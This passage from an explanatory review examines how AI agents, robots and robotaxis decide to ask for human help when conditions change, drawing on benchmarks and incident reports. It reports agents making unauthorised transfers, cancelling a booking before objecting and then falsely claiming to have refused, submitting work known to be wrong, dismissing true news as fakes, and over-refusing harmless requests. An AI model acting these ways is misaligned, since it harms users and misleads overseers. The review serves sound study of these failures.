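| Changed arrangements, by attempt | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The trained trigger was far better than the conformal methods at identifying the steps on which the robot needed help in familiar arrangements, but it lost this advantage in changed ones. The share of steps needing help rose from about 27% to 43%, while the share of those steps on which the trigger asked for help fell from 78% to 43%. Its requests were still fairly precise, at 73%, so its main failure was not asking when the robot needed help. The conformal methods had a higher F1 in changed arrangements, but asking at every step would have scored higher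 still.

The trigger did better at predicting whether a whole attempt in a changed arrangement would fail, but it scored only slightly higher than a method that flagged every attempt. That method scored 0.77 because 63% of the attempts failed.

In failed attempts, which lasted about 15 steps, the trigger first asked for help after an average of 5.6 steps, compared with 7.9 for the other version. The marked steps had trained it to react when progress stopped, which is earlier than the CoinRun agent did. It also interrupted more often, with an average of 0.71 requests per successful attempt, compared with 0.12. The test did not measure whether a person's help would have rescued the failed attempts.

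Training the trigger on more varied examples seemed to help it handle a larger change. Karli and colleagues tested their trigger on 500 simulated attempts at other tasks by a differently trained version of the robot model. A trigger trained only on familiar arrangements had an F1 of 0.51, lower than the roughly 0.6 that would result from flagging every attempt. Adding the changed arrangements to its training raised the F1 to 0.75, and a trigger trained in the simulation itself reached 0.92. The results varied a good deal between repetitions, but they suggest that a trigger for unfamiliar situations needs training on several kinds of change.

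### What simulated experts leave out

The experts in the game experiments are programs. Trinh and colleagues trained theirs with the coins already moved, and those in YRC-Bench either trained in the changed environment or followed rules written for the task. The expert is therefore always prepared for the change before the agent asks for help. But after a real structural break, a human expert may be as out of date as the model, or may need a day to find out what has happened.

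A program can also take over for a single step and hand back control at the next, as often as the agent asks. A person would need time to understand the situation first, so Trinh and colleagues suggest studying longer handovers. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that their experts lack the variability and biases of human operators and that the penalty for asking is fixed. In practice, the burden of a request depends on how busy people are, and it can rise sharply if many machines ask at once, as a fleet of robotaxis did.

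Expert quality matters too. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, 2026) compared methods for a learning agent to consult an existing industrial controller that is competent but imperfect. Each method did best on some kinds of task and failed on others, and methods that relied on the controller mainly during training collapsed when the controller was less well tuned in use. These failures had not shown up when researchers tested each method separately without imperfect experts. Random asking in CoinRun may be equally fragile, since its success depends on an expert who gives good advice whenever the agent asks.

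## Tests of software and office agents that can ask a person

Office agents work with code, databases, bookings and payments, and they sometimes need information that only a colleague knows. Researchers usually test whether these agents ask for help by removing a piece of information from a task or adding one that contradicts another. The situations these tests create are only analogous to outdated training. An agent that has no figure for a refund limit may notice that it needs one, but an agent that learned last year's limit can finish the task without noticing the error. Failing to ask about missing information therefore suggests that an agent may also fail to ask when its beliefs are obsolete, but passing shows only that it can ask when something is missing.

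### Obstacles hidden in ordinary tasks

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks that leading models could mostly solve and hid three to five obstacles in each. Half the tasks involve changing software and half writing database queries. Of the 1,131 obstacles, 42% are missing information, such as a query about "quick" pit stops that doesn't define quick. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as which countries count as the Middle East, and 22% are contradictions. The researchers rejected obstacles that an experienced developer could get past with a standard default, such as three retries. They also checked that models almost never passed the tasks without help.

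The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague is another language model that has a list of the obstacles. If a question targets one of them, it supplies the missing information. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question".

Most obstacles become apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the obstacles when it could explore the database, but only 11% when all it could do was read the task description and ask questions.

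The score for asking, called Ask-F1, combines precision P, the share of questions that target an obstacle, with recall R, the share of obstacles found:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a task has five obstacles and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 4/50, or 8%, so it scores 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An agent that found the same four with five questions would score 80%.

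In the table, success means solving a task in at least one of three attempts.

| Model and type of task | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Obstacles found | Relevant questions | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
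| GPT-5.3 Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The drops are steep partly because an agent has to resolve every obstacle to solve a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four obstacles would find all four in only 14% of attempts. But the recall figures are also low. GPT-5.3 Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although each task had about four obstacles.

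One of GPT-5.4's failures resembles acting on an obsolete belief. According to the documentation, the "economic_resilience" column did not exist in the production database, but the model used it to identify "stable economic conditions".

Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Trinh and colleagues report that, when it had nobody to ask, it did this in 45% of the database failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. When it could ask, in 8 of 20 such failures it still submitted work despite clear evidence that the work was wrong.

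### Training an agent to ask

The same researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted an obstacle and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it also gained points equal to the share of obstacles it had found. The researchers trained one copy on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested them on 30 new tasks of each type.

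The charts in *HiL-Bench* show that training on database tasks raised Ask-F1 on new database tasks from 18% to 46%, and success from 11% to 24%. Training on software tasks raised Ask-F1 on new software tasks from 4% to 21%, and success from 1% to 7%. The skill also partly carried over to the other kind of task, as the copy trained only on software reached an Ask-F1 of about 30% on database tasks, and the copy trained only on databases reached about 12% on software tasks.

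With 30 test tasks, a rise of 6 percentage points in success is only about two tasks, so the gains in Ask-F1 are better evidence. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve. A simpler explanation is that it learned to expect several obstacles in every task, because every task had some. Precision rose along with recall, so the model did not just ask more questions at random, but ruling out a habit of asking would require a test that included tasks with nothing missing.

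The reward also permits many needless questions. In a task with four obstacles, finding a new one earns 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end, while an irrelevant question loses 0.1. Asking therefore increases the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new obstacle is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. A colleague who had to answer these questions might well prefer a higher threshold.

### Newer models and different software

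Newer models succeed much more often. Scale Labs, the company behind the test, maintains an updated ranking, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 was first with a success rate of 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. The top rate is about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6, which has 38.3% on this list. Opus 4.6 had a combined rate of 24% in the paper, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

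The ranking is based on success, so an agent can do well on it while asking many needless questions. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, which makes it easier for developers to train models on similar ones.

The software around a model matters too. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the tasks in commercial coding programs. With the usual settings, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 7% of them and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, solved 3%. Adding a new tool for asking and firm instructions to use it raised Codex's score to 53% and its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. The best version of Claude Code reached only 15%. It responded more to a rule against inferring missing details from existing code than to orders to ask.

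Such instructions suit a test in which every task has obstacles, but an agent that must always ask would be a nuisance in an office where most tasks have none.

### Testing in pairs

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes agents for going ahead when they shouldn't and for holding back unnecessarily. The test has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated work environments. In one task in each pair, the agent should go ahead. The other task changes one detail in the request, the data or the available tools, so that the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. For example, a user asks for a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of a privacy law. In the altered version, the file is marked 2024 but the official registry lists 2025.

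An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. One that never asks gets every sound task right and every altered task wrong, while one that always asks does the opposite. Each would score 50% on a simple average over all the tasks, but each scores 0% on pairs. If an agent ignores the details and goes ahead at random with probability a, its chance of getting a pair right is

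a(1 − a),

which is never more than 25%. To do better, the agent has to respond to the detail that differs.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models. The table shows three of them and the average.

| Model | Went ahead correctly | Stopped correctly | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
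| Average of all 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost the same paired score, but Gemini more often went ahead when it should have stopped, and Claude more often failed to go ahead when it should have. The choice between them depends on how serious each error is, which the paired score doesn't measure.

The hardest tasks were those with conflicting evidence, such as the one about the privacy law. The models got an average of 28% of these pairs right, compared with 67% when the agent lacked a necessary tool. That is a bad sign for agents with outdated training, because what they learned will often conflict with current documents. But all these models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and the progress on HiL-Bench suggests that newer ones may do better.

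### Acting before objecting

An agent can also notice a problem too late. In one task, the user asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which would leave the passenger without a booking.

Liu and colleagues sorted all the runs in which the agent should have stopped:

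- In 59.9%, it held back and refused or asked for clarification.
- In 17.8%, it held back but never explained that there was a problem.
- In 19.7%, it went ahead without objecting.
- In 2.6%, or 115 runs, it acted and then claimed to have refused.

The last group is small but dangerous, because the user is falsely assured that nothing happened. It made up 10.1% of GPT-5.1's runs and 8.6% of GPT-5.2's on tasks that involved changing something. Both models also made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

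The models often failed despite having the information they needed. When the problem could emerge only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the result that revealed it. The models were also no more careful when their actions would change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only involved reading and reporting.

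Developers could prevent some of these failures without changing the model, by having other software block irreversible actions until certain checks are complete. This would have saved the flight booking if someone had thought to require rebooking before cancelling.

### The thresholds models already have

A model behaves as if it had a threshold for asking, even without instructions about costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, estimated these thresholds for eight models, using records of human decisions. The models predicted whether guests would cancel hotel bookings, whether a lender would approve loans, whether people would consider Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films someone would prefer. A fifth set of records, on the question of whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, served as an extra check.

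Each prompt included a statistic, such as the lender's 91% approval rate for applicants with credit scores above 700, that indicated how reliable the model's prediction was likely to be. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers took the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time as its implied threshold.

The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Under the rule described earlier, a threshold of t implies that an error is 1/(1 − t) times as bad as asking. GPT-5-mini therefore acted as if an error was about twice as bad as asking, and GPT-5-nano as if it was about 11 times as bad. Llama 3.3 70B's estimated threshold was above 100%, meaning the model tended to escalate even when the statistic indicated near-certainty. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

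The models also misjudged their own accuracy. When the researchers left out the statistic and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated, they found overconfidence in 201 of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini's errors in different situations cancelled out, so it looked well calibrated on average. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points in one situation and overestimated it by up to 27 in another.

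DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the thresholds. The table shows how often two models chose correctly between acting and escalating when an error counted as four times as bad as asking, which made the right threshold 75%.

| Intervention | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stating the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
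| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen3.5 9B on worked examples worked better still. The examples showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of asking. Under the standard wording, the trained model made the right choice every time, even on the film questions, which it had not seen in training.

However, the model had learned to do the calculation but not to estimate its own accuracy. Without the statistic, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its rate of right choices fell to about 84%. When an error was four times as bad as asking, the rate was 48% to 68%. A structural break, such as the lender becoming stricter, would cause a similar problem. The prompt could still contain the 91% from past records, and the model would calculate correctly from an outdated number.

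### Outdated requests and outdated assumptions

Two other tests come closer to this situation. In one of them, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave coding agents 200 bug reports about problems someone had already fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone, but the agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The request is out of date here, not the model, but the agent still has to check whether an old description still holds.

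Telling GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug first, then either fix it or leave the code alone, raised the share of already fixed bugs that it correctly left alone from 60.5% to 88.5%. Telling it only to reproduce the bug, without mentioning that it could leave the code alone, lowered the share to 47.5%. But the fuller instructions also raised the share of partly fixed bugs that it wrongly left alone, from 77.3% to 93.6%.

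*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested agents on real events that happened after their training cutoffs. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March 2026. A direct question asks whether Hoare is alive. An indirect question names no one and asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a new book. The researchers kept an indirect question only if the model, without web search, suggested the person every time. If the model left the person out when it could search, it had probably found out about the change.

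Eight leading models, set to reason at length, nearly always answered the direct questions about deaths correctly. With their own search tools, their accuracy was typically 27.5 percentage points lower on the indirect questions. For people who had left office, the typical gap was 15 points. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to check whether someone still holds office because offices change hands routinely. If so, models will be least likely to check things that have always been stable, where a structural break does the most damage.

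In 13 of 15 combinations of model and reasoning setting, more than three-quarters of the failures about deaths occurred because the agent never checked whether the person was still alive, rather than because it searched poorly. These agents had a search engine but no person to ask. They would probably also fail to ask a colleague, since an agent that doesn't suspect a change has no reason to ask about one.

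### How to build a paired test for a real structural break

A better test would combine parts of these experiments. Suppose the company in the refund example had trained an agent on its records up to March, before the manager began reviewing refunds above €50. The company could write two versions of a task in which a letter requests an €80 refund, giving both the same date in May so that the agent couldn't use the date to tell them apart. In the changed version, the ledger would show recent large refunds waiting for approval. In the unchanged version, it would show that the company had paid them at once.

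No message would announce the new rule. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) uses changes of this kind, which the instructions don't mention but agents can detect with their tools. The test needs the ledger because, without some trace of the change, the two versions would look identical and no agent could be expected to get more than 25% of the pairs right.

To confirm that the agent had learned the old rule, the company would first run it without the recent ledger and keep only the letters for which it always paid at once, much as Phukan and colleagues did with their indirect questions. The company would also give the agent the ledger and ask it directly whether the rule had changed. An agent that answered correctly but still paid the €80 would have been able to understand the ledger but failed to check it before paying.

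A simulated manager could explain the new rule if the agent asked a relevant question. To pass a pair, the agent would have to pay the refund without asking in the unchanged version and ask before paying in the changed one. The payment log would record the order of events, so an agent that paid first and objected afterwards would fail.

The test should also include requests that the new rule doesn't affect, such as a €30 refund that the agent should still pay at once. An agent that started asking about every refund after seeing one change would then lose points. Some old behaviour similarly remains valid in *EvoArena* (2026), which has a series of versions of each environment.

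Fifty letters about the same refund rule would test only one change that makes an agent's training out of date. A convincing result would need many different changes, with entire kinds left out of training. For example, developers could train an agent on changes to company rules and test it on changes to laws or software.

Changes are much rarer in ordinary work than in a paired test, so an agent that passed 80% of the pairs could still ask as many as 200 needless questions in every 1,000 ordinary letters.

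## What deployed systems did when the world had changed

Evidence of how deployed systems respond to changes that weren't arranged as tests comes from users' posts, company statements, news reports and safety filings. These cases show that a failure can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people seldom write about the conversations and car journeys in which nothing went wrong. The cases are more useful for working out how a change led to a mistake and what it took to correct it.

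### Evidence of a change taken for a trick

On 17 November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Its training data ended in 2024, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. According to the news site BusinessGhana, Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results to prove the date. The model replied that he was trying to trick it with AI-generated material, and described supposed "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. When he turned it on, the model confirmed the headlines he had given it, accepted the date and apologised, writing that its "internal clock was wrong".

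The headlines were true both times, but the first time they came from Karpathy and the second time from a search that the model ran itself. Bayes' rule shows why that can matter so much:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | it is 2025) / P(evidence | the user is faking it).

Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the year is 2025 and not a trick. Articles supplied by the user might be only twice as probable if the year really is 2025, because a forger could also produce convincing ones. They would raise the odds to 1 to 500, and more articles would add little, because someone who can forge one can forge several. But a user can't easily forge the results of the model's own search. If those results are 100,000 times as probable in a real 2025, the odds rise to 200 to 1. Gemini 3 presumably did no such calculation, but its replies fit this pattern.

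The model's worst mistake in this example is starting with the wrong odds about the date. People always use a model after its training data end, so it should expect the date to be later than anything in those data and treat Karpathy's claim as unsurprising.

A model that suspects a trick also has no reason to ask for help from the user who is trying to correct it. Under the earlier rule, the threshold for answering falls as the user becomes more likely to be wrong. With the same penalties as before, 100 for an error and 5 for asking, a model that considers the user 98% likely to be wrong has a threshold of 1 − 0.98 − 0.05, or −0.03. Confidence can't be negative, so under this rule the model answers without asking, however unsure it is.

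Some suspicion is reasonable, since people try to fool chatbots with false documents. Gemini 3 could have replied that it couldn't check the date and suggested turning on search.

Google's previous model had a similar problem. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, one user reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in the ordinary web app but gave the date as May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. A reply attributes the difference to the search and other tools in the app. Another user showed the model a picture from a security camera, and it responded that the year was wrong. After the user played along, the model eventually accepted that it was in April 2024 and receiving information from 2025, apparently more readily than the explanation that its training was out of date.

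Search doesn't always remove the suspicion. In February 2026, a user published parts of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning on questions it had answered with search on. It correctly named Pete Hegseth as the head of the US Department of War, but in its reasoning it had treated the 2026 news reports as satire or an alternate reality. On another question, it took the date in its instructions, 12 February 2026, as a further sign that someone was testing it. The user found its final answers nearly always reasonable, so the main harm was wasted effort. The harm could be greater if an agent mistook real payments for a simulation, although none of these questions involved any action.

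A model can also deny a change without suspecting the user of anything. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) describes asking ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the prize, which she had won three months earlier. ChatGPT replied that she had not won it, and that Earp was probably thinking of the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize, which she had shared in 2024. When Earp pasted in a passage from a *New York Times* article published the day before, ChatGPT replied that the newspaper had made a mistake and should correct it.

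The Sakharov Prize was real, and it gave ChatGPT a plausible explanation for the conflict. But the model presented a mere gap in its knowledge as proof that the event had not happened. The Nobel Peace Prize is awarded every year, so once any model has been in use for a year, there will be a winner missing from its training data. A better reply would have been that it had no record of the award and needed to check. Earp found a source on the prize with a quick Google search.

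### Robotaxis that all asked at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark in much of the city. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the reply.

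Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's public account of the day, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. It also describes a spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog and delayed some cars. According to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at intersections for replies, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Fortune describes cars stopping abruptly with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

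A queue like this grows quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. If 12 requests arrive each minute and the assistants can handle 10, after 55 minutes 110 cars are waiting and the newest will wait 11 minutes. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be enough when cars need help at different times, but a blackout makes many of them need it at once.

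In the 11 hours from noon, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. Not all of these stops were related to dark signals, and Waymo notes that some may have been caused by heavy traffic or other drivers' erratic behaviour, so dividing 1,593 by 7,000 would not give a failure rate. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, about 60 at most, people had to retrieve it.

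Neither account gives the number of confirmation requests or the share in which the assistant told the car to change its plan. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how many requests were needless. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated several companies, not only Waymo, and reported "a stunning lack of transparency" about their use of remote assistants.

The cars' training covered how to cross a dark intersection, and the right way to do so had not changed, but their rule for asking for help was out of date. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early on, when it had fewer cars, and the requests had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, each request lengthened the wait for the others. This sharply raised the cost of asking, c, but the cars kept asking as if c were unchanged.

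Waymo responded by giving its cars more information. Its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars treat a dark signal there as part of the blackout and proceed "more decisively", with fewer requests. The company also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, much like the monitor for the refund chatbot described earlier. One car meets only a few dark signals, which could be isolated faults, but the company receives requests from hundreds of cars and can recognise a citywide change. Both measures are specific to blackouts, so they may not help with the next unusual event.

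Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, focuses more on what a car does while it waits. Under the industry's usual classification, a level 3 car needs human backup within its intended conditions and a level 4 car does not. Smith argues that a car belongs in level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits or brings itself to a safe stop, but arguably belongs in level 3 if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests one by one without considering which car is in the way could prolong a jam.

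Office agents also have to decide whether to ask for help. An agent loses much less by asking if it can do other work while it waits for a manager's reply than if it has already cancelled a flight and can't rebook it.

### Robotaxis that drove into closed lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the federal road safety agency in July, describes 13 times Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between cones closing off a lane. The report attributes the May entries to cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

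These two causes need different remedies. Lowering the threshold for asking for help won't work if the car doesn't recognise the closure, because it has nothing to ask about. If it recognises the closure but ranks another hazard as more urgent, it has the information it needs but weighs it wrongly. A separate recall in May involved the second kind of fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road that detected a lane possibly too flooded to cross might slow down but not stop.

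Waymo suspended freeway driving and began updating its software on 16 June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also gave its remote assistants more ways to help, but they could use these only after a car had entered a zone. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that public freeway rides began returning on 29 July, first in Phoenix.

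The fix did not last. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places them on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The same week, another Waymo car appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

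California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. The closed-lane incidents involved no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping its cars off freeways, because they could not be trusted to abstain on their own.

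*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before returning to the state's freeways. Waymo plans to keep testing there with a trained specialist in the car, who can notice a closure that the car has missed.

Eleven incidents in 40 days show that two rounds of fixes were not enough, but they don't give a failure rate either, because the count leaves out the closures that the cars handled correctly. Claims Journal describes a similar pattern with school buses. Federal investigators are examining whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing the buses, and most of the violations came after the company had said the remedy was in place.

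In these incidents, the layout of a particular road had changed overnight, and the cars drove on as if it had not. Road closures are a familiar part of driving, so the incidents are not examples of a structural break. Together with the blackout, they show why a single setting for caution isn't enough. If Waymo had made its cars ask more readily about everything, the queue in December would have been longer, and a car that failed to recognise the cones would still have driven past them.

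### Sepsis alerts in the pandemic

A well-known case from medicine involved a lasting change in the patients. Many American hospitals use software from the medical-records company Epic to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software alerts staff when the risk is high, and each alert is also a request for a person's attention.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared sepsis alerts before and after COVID-19 patients began to arrive. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients afterward, but daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

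Some of the extra alerts were correct, because hospitals had postponed routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But the pandemic had also altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis at the University of Michigan's hospital, as Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. In the earlier notation, both p(x) and p(y | x) had shifted. The hospital's committee for clinical AI switched the software off in April 2020.

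The software kept applying the old pattern, and people with the authority to stop using it fixed the problem. The failure was noisy, which made it easier to catch than a silent one. A sudden rise in alerts or requests can be a sign of a change, provided someone is watching the total. Waymo's new alert for requests about dead signals uses the same idea.

### What developers now tell their models

Developers of chatbots have responded to outdated knowledge partly with written instructions. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation begins. In the November 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, the company gave the model the current date and its training cutoff. It told Claude to search for anything that might have happened since, and to take particular care over deaths, elections and appointments. In other prompts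 from 2025, Anthropic told Claude neither to confirm nor to deny claims about events after the cutoff if it couldn't search. A model that followed this rule would not have called Karpathy's articles fake or told Earp that the *New York Times* was wrong.

Google advises developers who use Gemini 3 to put the current year and the model's knowledge cutoff in the instructions. This is easy and probably helps, but Gemini 3 has also taken a stated date as a sign that it was being tested. The model's knowledge may also become unreliable before the stated cutoff, as the dated news questions showed. An instruction to search for recent changes works only if the model connects it with its current task, and the agents that Phukan and colleagues tested often failed to make that connection.

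Developers give broader guidance on when to ask a person. OpenAI tells its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of a question, which is Chow's rule without the numbers. This guidance is in its *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave. Anthropic notes in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It wants Claude to look for ways to ask someone a question and keep working in the meantime, or to make choices that people can easily reverse. It also says that stopping for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay right before a potentially destructive action.

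That advice would help an agent about to delete a folder, but it would help the refund agent less, because paying a customer €80 looks like routine work and no web search would find what the manager decided over lunch. Someone would first have to realise that the agent was still following the old rule. The company would then have to add the new rule to the agent's instructions or tell it to ask about any refund above a certain amount.

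## The cost of asking too often, and the people who are asked

A company could stop its refund agent from acting on an old rule by making it ask about every letter, but each question takes someone's time, and people who get too many questions tend to check them less carefully. The rule for when to ask uses c for the person's time and e for the chance that the person is wrong. It treats both as fixed, though in practice they can rise with the number of requests.

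### Needless refusals

Most measurements of excessive caution come from safety tests that check whether a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. Refusing is different from asking for help, but a model that does either unnecessarily is over-abstaining, and these tests show whether a cautious model is cautious about the right things.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. Llama 3 8B, for instance, refused to create a website featuring "debatable content". Models that refused more harmless requests were no better at refusing harmful ones (the correlation was −0.03). Airavata, which refused the highest share of harmless requests, still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

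A model that rarely refuses harmless prompts on an older test may still refuse many on a newer one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that six recent models refused at most 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an older test, but 15% to 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer one. Software outside the model can also block harmless requests. On another set of harmless prompts, Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6%, and in almost three-quarters of these cases separate filtering software had blocked the request. Retraining the model would not fix those cases, just as it would not stop an office agent from asking needless questions if the software around it required them.

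Models can refuse harmless questions very often in specialised fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at harmless biology questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. These figures are rough because there were only 12 such questions, each asked five times. Refusals also depended heavily on framing. Across harmless and riskier questions together, Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% under the standard framing and 86.7% under another. A developer who adds a cautious instruction could therefore get far more refusals, or requests for help, than intended.

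### Searching too much

Looking something up is less of a burden than asking a person, but models can overdo that too. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. They matched the two halves for length and subject, so a model couldn't use either to tell which questions were unanswerable. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" is unanswerable because it could mean the country or the American state, while the matching question specifies the country.

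Their cost measure, Tokens Per Correctness, divides the total cost of all replies by the number of correct ones. Declining an unanswerable question counts as correct. The cost of one reply is

g + 0.25x + 500s,

where g is the number of tokens the model writes, x is the number it reads and s is the number of searches. A reply with 200 tokens written, 4,000 read and two searches therefore costs 200 + 1,000 + 1,000, or 2,200. If half of such replies are correct, the cost per correct reply is 4,400.

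The table shows the average accuracy of the nine models. Each row also includes the answerable questions that the researchers matched to that kind of unanswerable question.

| Kind of unanswerable question | Answered correctly, no search | Answered correctly, with search | Declined correctly, no search | Declined correctly, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown, such as a future event | 40.7% | 60.2% | 65.0% | 60.4% |
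| False premise | 50.8% | 65.3% | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing context | 73.8% | 80.6% | 27.7% | 22.0% |

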